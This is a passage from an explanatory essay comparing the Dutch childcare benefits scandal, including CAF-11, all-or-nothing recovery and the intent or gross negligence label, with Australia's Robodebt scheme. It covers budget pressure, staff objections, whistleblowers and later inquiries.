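Satisfying the official was difficult. The signed childcare contract had to give its duration, the hourly rate, the total hours, the agency's fee and the child's name, address and date of birth. Parents also had to send invoices, timesheets, payslips, bank statements and annual accounts. Mohamed El Bali, who ran a childminding agency, told the inquiry that Toeslagen enclosed an A5 return envelope with its request, but that his first client's papers were nearly as thick as a telephone directory.

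An official who found a flaw in this paperwork could set the benefit to nil. The committee listed flaws such as a wrong date of birth, a missing signature and a mistake in the hourly rate. Roeland Cooijmans, a judge in Rotterdam, had seen cases in which Toeslagen set the benefit to nil because the contract lacked the child's address or postcode. Nobody in those cases doubted that the child lived at home and had gone to the childminder, and Cooijmans pointed out that a parent could have proved the address in ten other ways.

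Toeslagen also lost papers that parents had sent, sometimes by registered post. El Bali said staff first blamed the parents, then blamed a fault at the scanning centre in Heerlen when he showed them proof of postage. Either way, the parents had to send everything again, and some had kept no copies.

An internal memo of August 2009 reported unrest among staff about cases where they could plainly see that something was wrong but were not allowed to depart from the work instruction. A Toeslagen manager, Monique van de Bospoort, later testified that the organisation assessed employees on whether they had followed the prescribed steps.

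Human checks were nominal in both schemes. Australian officers lacked the information to tell whether an averaged debt was real, while Dutch officials could often see that a child had been in care but had no authority to accept the evidence as sufficient. In 2021 the two responsible state secretaries (junior ministers) admitted that Toeslagen had breached principles of good administration by failing to make clear what it wanted from parents and by making it needlessly hard for them to prove their entitlement.

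### How CAF suspected a group

A family could also come under suspicion because CAF was investigating its childminding agency, even if the family had no high score and its own papers showed no irregularities.

The signals that started a case varied in quality. Some were financial, such as timesheets that did not add up or logins to several parents' accounts in quick succession from one internet address. Others concerned the childcare itself, such as too few progress meetings between an agency and its childminders. Investigators assumed that an agency careless about quality would probably be careless with money too. The investigation service that had suggested this link recommended researching whether it existed, but nobody did. The tax authority and the municipal health services (GGD), which inspect childcare, still built a joint project on the assumption and passed cases to CAF.

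Once CAF had a signal, staff requested data on every parent connected to it, including income, family relationships, bank accounts and nationality. From 2014 they summarised the results in a "quick scan", which colleagues discussed at a fortnightly meeting. They had no fixed policy for choosing the next step, so they relied mainly on experience. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens read the minutes of these meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had influenced those choices. It could not check earlier years this way, because nobody took minutes before 2018.

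In an early 2014 case that Toeslagen called Arena, the tax authority had found false deductions for charitable gifts in 120 to 150 income tax returns, filed from an internet address it linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. It suspected that someone had exploited these taxpayers. Toeslagen nevertheless retrieved data on every Ghanaian national who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 childcare benefit applicants. The regulator could not find out why. The quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax authority said it had taken no further action against Ghanaian applicants, but the regulator could not verify this.

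In the other case, called Beilen, two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud inquiry had become active again. Toeslagen retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014. It classed 246 of them as risky and decided to summon them by letter to a tax office counter.

When CAF suspected an agency, officials presumed that about 80 per cent of its clients were in the wrong and 20 per cent were honest, a rule of thumb known as "80/20". Even if the estimate was right, officials could not use it to identify the honest parents. For an agency with 300 parents, it implied that about 60 were innocent, and stopping everyone's benefit would hurt all 60 until they could prove it. The presumption was also likely to affect how officials read the evidence, because a missing invoice looks more suspicious when the parent is already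 presumed guilty.

Toeslagen had good reason to know that it should not treat an agency's clients as a group. In 2009 several dozen parents and two agencies complained to the National Ombudsman that Toeslagen had suspended payments to all the clients of a suspected agency. It had no specific suspicion against the individual parents and did not warn them, and its later letters did not mention that they could object. In February 2010, three years before CAF began its work, the Ombudsman ruled that Toeslagen had failed to inform the parents properly.

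### The events of CAF-11

The CAF-11 case began when tax officials thought they saw signs of fraud in GGD inspection reports on a childminding agency. CAF investigated the agency and its childminders. In 2014, Toeslagen stopped the benefit for the agency's clients before any official had established that a particular parent had done wrong.

Parents then had to prove they were entitled to the money. Toeslagen asked for contracts, timesheets and proof of payment, the same kinds of documents it demanded in other intensive checks. Many parents sent what they had, but officials judged it insufficient, often without clearly explaining what was missing. Toeslagen therefore set the benefit to nil for entire years and reclaimed advances that parents had long since passed on to their childminders.

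This sequence made the suspicion very hard for parents to disprove. The suspicion came from an investigation of the agency, but officials demanded evidence about each family's paperwork. A parent could not answer a claim that the agency was fraudulent, and any flaw in her own contract seemed to confirm that claim. Losing the benefit also made it harder to pay the childminder, which could create a payment shortfall that justified further recovery.

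Nobody at a senior level seems to have tested the original investigation until May 2019. The head of the tax authority then asked a team leader to examine the file, according to PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), a reconstruction for the finance ministry. The team leader compared the investigation with the tax authority's own audit handbook and found it unsound. The records were scattered and incomplete, and they gave no clear picture of what the investigators had done or concluded. They did not justify how Toeslagen later treated the parents. In March 2019, the responsible state secretary, Menno Snel, had still believed there were signs of fraud by both the agency and the parents.

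Toeslagen had missed an earlier chance to settle. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State dismissed the tax authority's appeal in the case of a CAF-11 parent, upholding a lower court ruling that had granted her benefit for a period and awarded damages. A week later Toeslagen's managers discussed the ruling and a memo from their legal coordinator, Sandra Palmen, and decided to negotiate with the lawyer for a group of parents. The lawyer wanted a single settlement sum for all her clients. Toeslagen insisted that parents hand over evidence before it would compensate them, although such demands had caused much of the trouble. The talks broke down that June. Toeslagen tried again after the Ombudsman published a critical report on the case in August, but those talks also failed over the demand for evidence.

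### What all-or-nothing recovery did to a family

The largest losses came from the way Toeslagen calculated what a parent had to repay. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and a parent is entitled to a benefit covering 80 per cent of it. She receives €8,000 in advances and must pay the other €2,000 herself. She passes all the benefit on to the childminder but can afford only €1,500 of her own share, so she still owes the childminder €500.

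Under a proportional rule, she keeps 80 per cent of the costs she has actually paid:

0.80 × 9,500 = €7,600

She then repays €400. Toeslagen instead set the benefit for the year to nil and reclaimed all of it. A harsher proportional rule could reduce the benefit to match the fraction of her own share that she has paid, which is 75 per cent.

| Rule | Benefit she keeps | Amount she repays |
|---|---:|---:|
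| All-or-nothing | €0 | €8,000 |
| In proportion to the costs paid | €7,600 | €400 |
| In proportion to the own share paid | €6,000 | €2,000 |

Under all-or-nothing recovery she must repay €8,000, which is twenty times what the first proportional rule would require and four times what the harsher one would. She has already spent that money on childcare, as intended, so after repaying it she will have borne €9,500 of the costs, when her share was meant to be €2,000.

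The result would be the same if she had paid the full €2,000, including €500 in cash without a receipt. Even an official who believed her had to decide whether she could prove she had paid. A shortfall of a few euros could produce the same claim as one of a few hundred. When Toeslagen examined several years at once, the total could exceed €100,000. Milton Moreira Moreno told the inquiry that at 14 he had to work to help support his family, who would otherwise have had nothing to eat.

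### The intent or gross negligence label

Under the standard arrangement, parents had to repay their debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the woman in the example, that meant about €333 a month. If Toeslagen reclaimed the same amount for each of three years at once, she had to pay €1,000 a month.

For people who could not afford this, the tax authority could base the payments on what they could spare, again for 24 months. It would then stop actively collecting the rest, although it would still deduct it from certain refunds and back payments for another three years. A municipality could also help someone reach a voluntary debt settlement with all their creditors. But officials refused both arrangements to people whose debts they attributed to intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*).

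On paper, the label of intent or gross negligence required serious fault. Intent meant knowingly breaking the rules, or knowingly accepting a considerable chance of doing so. Gross negligence meant fault close to intent, for example when someone should have realised that their conduct could lead to an overpayment of benefit. To judge either fairly, an official would have to look at what the person had known and done.

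The tax authority often looked mainly at the amount instead. Until July 2013 it had 13 regional collection centres, and nobody can now reconstruct how they reached their decisions. The national centre that replaced them set threshold amounts to save time. It granted a personal payment plan for debts below the threshold. If a debt was above the threshold, an official assessed whether there had been intent or gross negligence. Government auditors later found that many of the officials making this difficult assessment knew little about debt collection. They also found no internal checks on whether staff followed the procedures.

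For almost two weeks in February 2016, officials tried to clear a backlog by automatically applying the label to childcare benefit debts of more than €3,000 a year and to other benefit debts of €5,000 or more. They labelled about 990 people this way, about 920 of them without any assessment of substance, according to the Tweede Kamer inquiry. The woman in the example would have crossed the childcare threshold with her €8,000 debt. Under the proportional rule, she would have owed €400 and stayed below it. Officials would have treated the size of her debt as a sign of guilt, although all-or-nothing recovery had inflated it.

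In August 2017, Toeslagen wrote a work instruction that gave its staff conflicting guidance on intent and gross negligence. It described them as a grey area that needed thorough investigation, but it also listed situations in which officials were to find one or the other. One was an income estimate that was wrong by €10,000 in one year. Another, for parents using 120 hours of childcare a month or less, was a discrepancy of more than 20 hours over at least three months. A parent whose working hours changed, or who got a better job, could meet these tests without hiding anything.

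Staff used even less judgement in voluntary debt settlements. From March 2015 the national centre drafted letters to debt counsellors using a program with built-in threshold amounts, and staff no longer assessed whether there were grounds for refusal in cases above those amounts. People could ask for a review, but the tax authority had already told their counsellor that it would neither join a settlement nor postpone payment. As a last resort, they could ask a court for statutory debt relief, but this was open only to people whose debts had arisen in good faith, which the label must have made hard to argue.

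Between 2012 and 2019 officials gave the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people who had asked for a personal payment plan. In 2020 the government examined a sample of 110 files and found that, by the standards then in force, it could no longer justify the label in 94 per cent of them. In most of the files the problem was a lack of documentation, so the figure does not show that 94 per cent of the people had acted innocently. But officials had denied people affordable repayment on a finding of serious fault, usually without recording enough to support it. In March 2021 the state secretaries conceded that the tax authority's handling of the label had not complied with the law.

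### Objections as a second check

A parent who disagreed with a decision could object within six weeks, and Toeslagen then had to reconsider the case. A second official could then notice a lost document or a contract that a colleague had read too strictly. Toeslagen came to rely on this stage. In its 2011 supervision plan, it expected to question people less often before acting and to make them object more often afterwards.

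An objection could work only if parents knew what they were objecting to. Cooijmans saw cases in which parents did not understand what they had done wrong, and Toeslagen did not explain it or ask the necessary questions even during the objection. If Toeslagen had lost their papers, parents could appear to have missed the deadline. Decisions could take far longer than the law allowed, and the Ombudsman criticised the long waits in CAF-11. While they waited, families had no benefit and often had the debt as well.

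The official reviewing a CAF-11 objection also had no clear account in the file of why the investigators suspected the agency's clients. The official might have treated that gap as a reason to restore the benefit. But an official who accepted the suspicion and looked only at the parent's documents was repeating the original check.

Some objections succeeded. In a June 2021 debate, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, the opposition MP Farid Azarkan claimed that Toeslagen had upheld more than half of objections. He did not say which cases or years he meant, and the state secretary neither confirmed nor denied the claim in her reply. If he was right, the objection process helped many families, but it also gave Toeslagen steady evidence that its first decisions were unreliable.

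Even a careful reviewer could do little for the woman in the example, because she had left €500 unpaid and the reviewer worked under the same all-or-nothing rule as the official who made the decision. She would have needed a court to change that rule.

### The Council of State

Parents whose objections were rejected could appeal to a district court and then to the Council of State. For years the Council upheld both parts of Toeslagen's reading of the law, under which a parent who could not account for the full costs had no entitlement and Toeslagen had to reclaim the entire sum. District judges could see the consequences in individual cases, but they knew the Council would probably overturn a milder ruling. The Council's approval also gave officials a strong reason to think the harsh outcome was lawful, whereas no court ever gave Robodebt's staff such a reason.

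The 2017 ruling for the CAF-11 parent broke with this pattern but left the general rule in place. On 24 April 2019 the Council of State annulled another decision to stop a parent's benefit. Officials interviewed by PwC saw that judgment as the point when the tax authority's view of CAF-11 began to change. The internal review of the file followed in May.

The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach on 23 October 2019. It held that a parent who had paid part of the costs was entitled to a corresponding part of the benefit. It also held that Toeslagen could consider the consequences for the parent and reclaim less than the full amount. The first change would reduce the claim in the example from €8,000 to €400, and the second would allow an official to reduce it further.

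### Whether the law required it

Toeslagen said in its defence that its officials had been carrying out a strict law. Gerard Blankestijn, its director from 2011 to 2018, testified that the legislation and the volume of cases had left them very little room for interpretation. He said they had acted in good conscience, though he now thought it had been almost impossible to do the job well.

The defence had some basis in the wording of the law. Article 26 of the Awir, the general law on income-related benefits, made a recipient liable for the whole of any amount to be reclaimed. But officials had to work out that amount before the article applied. In the example, reclaiming the €400 overpayment would have complied with it. Toeslagen reached €8,000 only by also reading the separate Childcare Act to mean that a parent with an incomplete payment or a faulty contract was entitled to nothing.

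Both parliamentary inquiries concluded that this harsh practice did not necessarily follow from the law. The 2020 questioning committee found that the administrative courts had helped to keep it going. The 2024 committee put more of the blame on parliament and the government for passing unclear laws. It concluded that the lack of clear rules had left Toeslagen to interpret the two acts, and that this interpretation had led to the all-or-nothing approach. It also found that the courts had known about the resulting distressing cases and ignored them.

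The strongest evidence for the inquiries' view is the Council of State's ruling of October 2019, which reached a different result even though parliament had not changed the relevant provisions. The milder reading had been available all along, but Toeslagen had chosen the strict one. Once the highest court had approved that choice, officials could fairly say that they were following the law, so an individual official would have struggled to reclaim only €400. The people at the top had a weaker excuse, because they could have changed the instructions or asked for clearer legislation. Peter Veld, who headed the tax authority from 2009 to 2015, conceded to the 2024 committee that they could have gone a step further on this point.

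## Savings targets, quotas and workplace pressure

Senior officials in both countries could have changed their staff's instructions, but their governments were counting on the money those instructions brought in. In Australia, ministers demanded savings, which became a figure in the federal Budget. DHS then turned that figure into a very large number of reviews for its staff to complete. Documents and sworn evidence support most of this account. The evidence on what individual officers had to deliver is weaker because it consists mostly of staff recollections, some of which DHS denied.

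### The political demand

By 2014, members of the DHS compliance branch, including Britton and Ryman, faced growing demands to carry out more compliance work, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The Royal Commission attributed these demands mainly to a general belief that welfare, and welfare compliance in particular, was a good source of savings. The branch was already under this pressure in June 2014, when it wrote its minute proposing wider use of averaging, six months before Morrison took over the portfolio.

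Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014 and met Campbell, the head of DHS, a week later. In an interview in January he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) treats this remark as part of the climate in which Robodebt took shape. By 22 January he had made clear to the public, the heads of both departments and two of their deputies that he intended to find budget savings in his portfolio. He asked DHS for a brief, and Campbell passed the request to her deputy, Malisa Golightly. The compliance branch already had a proposal, which the Commission found "precisely responsive" to the agenda he had set out.

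Finn Pratt, who headed DSS, told the Commission that a government's choice between possible savings depends partly on whether a measure is likely to pass the Senate and whether the money is "worth the political pain". A proposal presented as needing no new law therefore had an advantage, which may help explain why DHS was so reluctant to accept advice that Robodebt did need one.

Ministers publicly talked about people cheating the system, but the evidence before Holmes was that welfare fraud was minuscule. Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in February 2016, knew that fraud was a very small part of compliance work and that the public was confusing it with honest overpayment, but he did not issue a correction. The tone continued under his successor, Michael Keenan. In June 2018, Keenan approved a proposal to let DHS stop people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country, and added,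 "We can go harder with this measure."

### What the Budget promised

Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved Robodebt on 25 March 2015, and the scheme was due to start on 1 July. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio that year, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Some DHS employees later played down its importance by pointing to the number of other measures. But Robodebt was the largest part of the savings package, so they are very unlikely to have overlooked it.

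Witnesses told the Royal Commission that tight deadlines were normal in Budget work. Holmes accepted this but found that the time allowed was too short for a proposal of this size and complexity. The people designing it did not think it was ready. Holmes described a public service under intense pressure, including at senior levels, where the perceived need to "just get it done" meant people either kept their doubts to themselves or found that nobody listened.

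Poor relations between the two departments made this worse. When Withnell sent the DSS objections to two colleagues in January 2015, he wrote "DO NOT FORWARD". At DSS, the deputy secretary Serena Wilson had received legal advice against the proposal, and she later agreed that the advice was unequivocal. The Royal Commission accepted that she did not know DHS would go ahead with averaging anyway. It also concluded that she had avoided asking too closely how the scheme would work without averaging, because DHS resisted her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two years later she intentionally misled the Ombudsman about the scheme, and it classed this as corrupt conduct.

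Campbell's part is more disputed. She accepted before the Royal Commission that the document sent to Cabinet was apt to mislead it, but called her failure to correct it an "oversight". Holmes did not believe her, and concluded that Campbell had stayed silent because she knew that Morrison wanted the proposal and that the government could not get the promised savings without averaging. The anti-corruption investigators, who took evidence from more than 40 witnesses, found in 2026 that neither Campbell nor Morrison had engaged in corrupt conduct. They applied a legal definition of corruption to particular events, so the savings may still have influenced Campbell, but their finding is a reason for some caution about her motives.

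The government extended the scheme twice before the online system had been running for six months. The original measure covered three financial years, from 2010–11 to 2012–13. The mid-year budget update of 2015 added the next two, and the update of December 2016 added another three, up to 2017–18, according to the Commission extracts on Self Employed Australia's website. The last of those years had not yet begun, so the government was counting on recovering benefits it had not yet paid. The savings announced in December 2016 came from election commitments and contributed significantly to the Coalition's plan for a balanced Budget. Abandoning the scheme would therefore have left the government short of money it had budgeted for, as well as embarrassing its ministers.

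The government budgeted for A$4.772 billion in savings from Robodebt between 2014–15 and 2021–22, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme delivered about A$406 million, or 8.5 per cent of that. Running, suspending and winding back the scheme cost about A$971 million, or roughly A$2.40 for every dollar saved, even before the second class action settlement. The Commonwealth accepted the Commission's figure of A$565 million for the net loss.

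DHS's costing wrongly assumed that the hundreds of thousands of mismatches it had found for each past year would yield a proportionate amount of debt. Its officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years, which had probably yielded most of the money. DHS had also overestimated the average debt. A division that had to produce the budgeted savings from the remaining files was bound to struggle, however hard its staff worked.

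### Targets inside the department

Karen Harfield was general manager of the customer compliance division that DHS created in March 2016. She told the Royal Commission that by about September 2016 she knew DHS was averaging the income of more people than it had intended. She said senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, 2022).

The Commission read the documents the same way she did. Decision-makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. At the online system's rate of 20,000 notifications a week, DHS would have got through its original list of mismatches in about ten months. An officer who rang an employer and found that a person owed nothing would have completed one review and saved no money. Raising an averaged debt after an unanswered letter also completed a review, and it appeared to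 save thousands of dollars. These measures therefore rewarded raising false debts, even without an order to do so.

Pressure from senior management during 2016 produced results that the department reported to its minister as a resounding success, with unprecedented numbers of reviews. The briefings left out the system faults and staff concerns. Holmes concluded that the focus on savings and numbers meant it was "never an option to stop".

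### The brief that did not reach the secretary

DHS had already let bad news go unreported once, after the 2015 pilot, in which most recipients did not respond. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but an internal email of 25 November 2015 reported Withnell's advice that it was "not progressing to the Secretary".

The Commission could not establish why, but it set out two possibilities. Someone may have told Campbell the results in person because she preferred not to have them in writing. Or her staff may have withheld them because they were afraid to deliver bad news, a fear Britton had described in his evidence. Holmes thought neither possibility reflected well on Campbell's management. By that November the manual programme had been running for almost five months, so the brief could not have prevented its launch, but it could have warned Campbell more than seven months before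 the online system went live.

In early 2017 Campbell brought in the consultancy PwC to help with Robodebt's operating problems. The Commission found that when PwC had almost finished a report on the scheme's deficiencies, Campbell decided that the firm should not finalise or deliver it. Holmes inferred that Campbell thought the report would damage the department's reputation and her own.

Replacing the secretary did not end this reluctance. Leon, who followed Campbell at DHS, received the Solicitor-General's opinion against averaging on 24 September 2019. Her minister learned of it on 29 October, and DSS received it on 7 November. The Commission found no bad faith. It thought her hesitation might partly reflect a culture in both departments that long predated her and discouraged people from passing on unwelcome information. If the head of the department hesitated to tell her minister that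 the scheme was unlawful, a compliance officer had little reason to expect a team leader to welcome the same message.

### Quotas and quality checks at the desk

Chapter 13 of the Royal Commission's report describes a heavier workload, a culture change that put pressure on staff, and falling morale. Holmes warned readers not to assume that the employees who came forward spoke for everyone. People with bad experiences are more likely to make a submission. But she found a consistent theme in their evidence that the scheme had affected staff and harmed the well-being and morale of some.

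It remains unproven that officers had to meet personal quotas. The targets in the budget papers and Harfield's evidence applied to the programme as a whole. DHS must have divided the work among its staff, but not necessarily by giving each of them a number. The department's spokesman, Hank Jongen, maintained that staff working on income reviews did not have to meet weekly targets. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* quotes his reply that individual "performance recovery plans" and a programme called BOOST were completely separate processes. So even if he was right about weekly targets, DHS did have formal plans for officers whose performance it considered too low.

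Jongen's denial deserves only a little weight. The Commission found that DHS's media operation, for which he was the public voice, had answered critics in early 2017 by repeating standard lines without checking whether they were accurate. He may still have been right about quotas, but a statement from the department cannot settle the matter without the performance records behind it.

A former compliance officer in New South Wales told YourLifeChoices that they had failed some quality checks for being too empathetic and letting calls run too long. The officer had also lost marks for using the wrong phrases. When Centrelink had given a recipient incorrect information, the officer would say, "I'm sorry they told you that." The approved reply was "I'm sorry that's what you heard", which shifted the blame to the recipient.

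None of the faults the officer described concerned whether the debt was correct. If the account is accurate, an officer could pass the check by keeping a call short and following the script, even while the person they were speaking to was being charged for money they did not owe. Marking officers down for long calls can also work much like a quota. Helping someone reconstruct their pay from a job four years ago takes a long time, so an officer who does it gets through fewer calls and risks failing the check.

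Other staff also described the change in attitude. Taren Preston, a DHS social worker who returned from maternity leave during the scheme, told the Royal Commission of a culture of "so sad, too bad", The Canberra Times reported. In an anonymous submission, a former Centrelink employee said managers at one service centre had told staff to "shut up and just do our job" when they raised concerns about averaging, and had threatened and intimidated staff who wanted to take the matter higher (Johnson, 2023, *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*). Nobody tested that account in a hearing. Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer, has since brought a Federal Court case alleging mistreatment after she raised concerns (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

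Overwork seems to have made staff less willing to question decisions, even when nobody threatened them. Johnson reproduced a submission from a worker who spoke to people with debts every day and became so exhausted that they "stopped questioning decisions" they knew were wrong. The worker drank at lunch, took frequent sick leave and, out of shame, let callers abuse them. One account cannot show how common this was, but it shows how a person could move from dissent to deference while still believing the debts were wrong.

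### Training and labour hire

DHS did not properly consult its frontline staff before it introduced Robodebt. Another anonymous submitter recalled there being barely any information about the scheme when it began. Some employees told the Royal Commission that their training was inadequate and they felt at risk of making wrong decisions or giving people wrong advice about their rights. One Centrelink worker said there had been no training on the human side of the work, although many of the people he dealt with were in great distress.

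This gap was dangerous because the calls could be harrowing. Some officers felt unprepared for recipients who talked about harming or killing themselves. One reported listening to several suicide attempts over the phone and later being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Holmes recommended more social workers for both staff and recipients.

When the online platform failed, DHS needed staff to take recipients' calls, but Leon told the Commission that the government did not want to add public servants for this work. DHS was already relying more on short-term contracts, and in 2018 it began using labour-hire companies under an arrangement known in some documents as the "C1000".

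Leon described difficulties bringing in these workers. They joined a scheme whose experienced staff already worried about giving wrong advice, and most of the newcomers had probably never worked under the old system. Unlike a veteran such as Taylor, someone who arrived in 2018 and learned the job from the department's scripts could not compare the new process with the one it had replaced, and could reasonably have assumed that averaging was the normal way to calculate a debt.

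### The conduct taskforce

On the day the Royal Commission reported, the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) set up a taskforce to examine whether individual officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. The taskforce received 16 referrals. Holmes had referred only current public servants, since only they could still face a penalty, but agency heads could add former employees, and the responsible minister could refer former department heads.

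Two outside reviewers decided the cases. Stephen Sedgwick took current and former employees, and Penny Shakespeare took former agency heads. Their staff of at most ten worked in separate offices, with computer files that the rest of the agency could not open. The reviewers considered the evidence afresh instead of adopting the Royal Commission's conclusions. Some of the former heads argued that the law gave the reviewers no clear power over them. Parliament amended the law in August 2024 and validated the inquiries already under way.

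The results came out that September. Twelve of the 16 officials, including Campbell and Leon, had breached the code a total of 97 times. The New Daily reported the conclusion that these officials had lost their objectivity and had probably "drowned out" growing criticism of the scheme "to pursue an operational objective". That fits how DHS had measured its success. For a manager who had to deliver a set number of reviews, a legal doubt or a staff complaint mainly meant delay.

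The taskforce judged what particular people had done, so it could not resolve whether compliance officers had quotas. It held officials responsible for how they had responded to pressure, which counts against the idea that the pressure came only from ministers.

### Fraud politics in the Netherlands

Dutch officials faced a public panic about fraud. In April 2013 the television programme *Brandpunt* showed how gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands, registered them at an address and applied for benefits in their names. The applicants could be back in Bulgaria before anyone at Toeslagen looked at the file. The benefits were mainly for rent and health insurance, and the known loss was a few million euros, a tiny fraction of what Toeslagen paid out each year.

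The political reaction was out of proportion to that loss. Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, survived a vote of no confidence in May. The cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud, chaired by Prime Minister Rutte. The outcry led to CAF and hurried the risk model into use. Parents who claimed childcare benefits had little to do with the Bulgarian scheme, but their claims were among the largest, which made them an obvious target once the government wanted results.

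The Dutch funding arrangement differed from the Australian Budget measure but created a similar incentive. The government paid for additional anti-fraud work under a business case that required the work to earn back its cost. A benefit that officials stopped would count as a saving even if the parent had been entitled to it, at least until someone successfully objected. All-or-nothing recovery increased the apparent savings further by inflating the amounts claimed from parents. Toeslagen had adopted this harsh reading of the law years before the business case, so the need for revenue cannot have caused it, but that need did give managers a reason not to look for a milder reading.

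Toeslagen was under pressure to pay quickly as well as to prevent fraud. Weekers resigned in January 2014 after it failed to pay many people on time, partly because a new anti-fraud rule required recipients to use a single bank account in their own name. Within nine months, parliament had attacked the same minister for paying too easily and for paying too slowly. To avoid both complaints, Toeslagen managers needed staff to be fast and strict, which left little time for parents whose papers were nearly right.

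The 2020 questioning committee blamed politicians for much of this. It found that the wish to run an efficient system and prevent fraud had led to laws and working practices that made it almost impossible to do justice to individual circumstances. For frontline Dutch officials, though, the best-documented demand was to follow the prescribed steps, as Van de Bospoort described. Staff were already complaining about this four years before the Bulgarian affair.

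## Australian staff who objected and what happened to them

Australian staff began to object within months of the manual programme's start in July 2015. Most objectors raised questions with their managers. Others quietly helped recipients, spoke to journalists, went through their union or left. The Canberra Times reported that several objectors told the Royal Commission nobody had taken their concerns seriously. One was Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who had noticed that the new process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. Over about a year, she took her complaint from her supervisor up to the head of the department.

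### Colleen Taylor's complaint

In a podcast interview, *The woman who exposed Robodebt*, Taylor recalled that her colleagues doubted averaging as soon as they heard about it at a staff briefing in 2015. She was speaking years later, when the scheme's outcome was well known, but her memory is plausible because officers who had spent years getting pay dates from employers knew what an annual average left out.

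In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and the Compliance Help Desk, and her complaint was no longer only about missing information. According to passages of the Commission's report quoted in The Mandarin, she said officers had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" and collude in raising one, and concluded that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act".

In the invented case of the woman who lost her job in November, an officer would have disregarded her sixteen reports of nil income and applied the average. Taylor objected to a rule that made staff act against information they could see on the file.

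Her complaint also undercut the defence that averaging was a "last resort", because it is hardly a last resort if the file already contains better evidence. DHS officials later repeated that defence "with metronomic regularity", according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary.

Taylor used the word "fraudulent" in an email to her superiors, which was strong language for a public servant. She was telling them that the department required its own staff to be dishonest. A lawyer might have chosen another term, but her message was clearly more than a routine question about procedure.

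She then took her concerns to her assistant director and her director, but the process did not change. People at that level may have had little power to change it, because the rule came from a Budget measure and senior managers were counting completed reviews. A director who agreed with Taylor would have had to tell those managers that the measure was producing false debts, a few months before the online platform was due to start producing many more.

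### The email to Kathryn Campbell

On 25 January 2017, when the scheme was in the news every day, Kathryn Campbell emailed the department's staff, falsely assuring them that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. She also complained of misrepresentations in the media. The Commission found that she had not responded to the substance of the criticism.

DHS had made almost the same promise of "no change" in its March 2015 proposal to Cabinet. Ministers who didn't know how the proposal had developed could easily have believed it, but in 2017 Campbell was making the promise to the staff who had been applying the averages.

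Taylor replied that there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" in the things Campbell said were the same. That dated the change to mid-2015, when the manual programme began. Most public criticism at the time concerned the online system, which was only about six months old. Taylor had correctly traced the problem to the earlier change in what counted as evidence, so repairing the website would not solve it.

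The Attorney-General's Department dates her email to 25 January, the same day as Campbell's, while The Mandarin dates it to February. On either date, Campbell had it at least five months before DHS resumed averaging in August.

According to The Mandarin, Taylor wrote because she feared that others were misleading Campbell. If Holmes was right that Campbell had known since 2015 that the assurance to Cabinet was misleading, Taylor was explaining something Campbell already knew. A clear account of the facts can help a badly informed superior, but it has much less effect on one who has reasons not to act on them.

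The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns of either Taylor or the whistleblower who had gone to the press that month. According to The Northern Daily Leader, it also found that she repeatedly showed no interest in hearing about problems, whoever raised them. She was interested in critical media interviews, because they might supply a "good line for us to use in the future". The New Daily reported that in 2024 the conduct taskforce included an inadequate response to whistleblower complaints among Campbell's 12 breaches.

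Taylor left DHS in July 2017, a month before averaging resumed. She gave evidence to the Commission on 13 December 2022. The next day Bill Shorten, the Labor minister then responsible for Services Australia, praised her in a newspaper column, the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. He quoted her 2017 warning that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", and suggested she should get some of the medals her bosses had received. Shorten was also using her evidence against his political opponents, so his column is more reliable on what she said than on who was to blame.

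### Going to the press

The whistle-blower of January 2017 said staff had orders not to correct errors, much the same complaint as Taylor's. DHS publicly dismissed it. The Commission found that people working on the department's media response wanted to get criticism "shut down as quickly as possible".

Other inside information reached journalists. The Robodebt Royal Commission's exhibit list includes a Guardian report based on internal Centrelink records that revealed flaws in the debt recovery system. A speaker from the Human Rights Law Centre, a legal advocacy organisation, later said at a UNSW Centre for Ideas event that much of the Guardian's important reporting on Robodebt would have been impossible without people brave enough to speak up.

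The government's treatment of recipients gave staff good reason to stay anonymous. When people complained publicly about their debts in early 2017, the government used the media for what the Commission called a counter-attack, which included singling out some of them. Alan Tudge used information about recipients to distract from criticism and discourage more of it. Holmes considered this an abuse of ministerial power, made worse because many of the people it was likely to affect were vulnerable and depended on his department for their income. Compliance officers knew these recipients' files and could see what had happened to them, so an officer thinking of talking to a reporter could reasonably expect no better treatment.

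The whistle-blower seems to have achieved more by going to the press than Taylor did by going through her managers. In February, within weeks of the whistle-blower's claims, DHS added its limited manual step. Tudge was also facing many angry recipients, welfare groups and journalists, so the change was not due to the leak alone.

### The union

Staff who did not want to complain under their own names could go through the Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU), which represented DHS workers. Its acting national secretary wrote to Tudge, bypassing the managers who had not acted on Taylor's complaint. The letter is in the Commission's exhibits, among briefing papers on the online system from January 2017.

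Melissa Donnelly, the union's national secretary, and Lisa Newman, a former deputy national president, gave evidence the day before Taylor. According to Shorten's column, Newman described DHS as a department in crisis, with high turnover, frequent absences and low morale. He wrote that staff, the union and recipients had all protested persistently and that nobody had listened.

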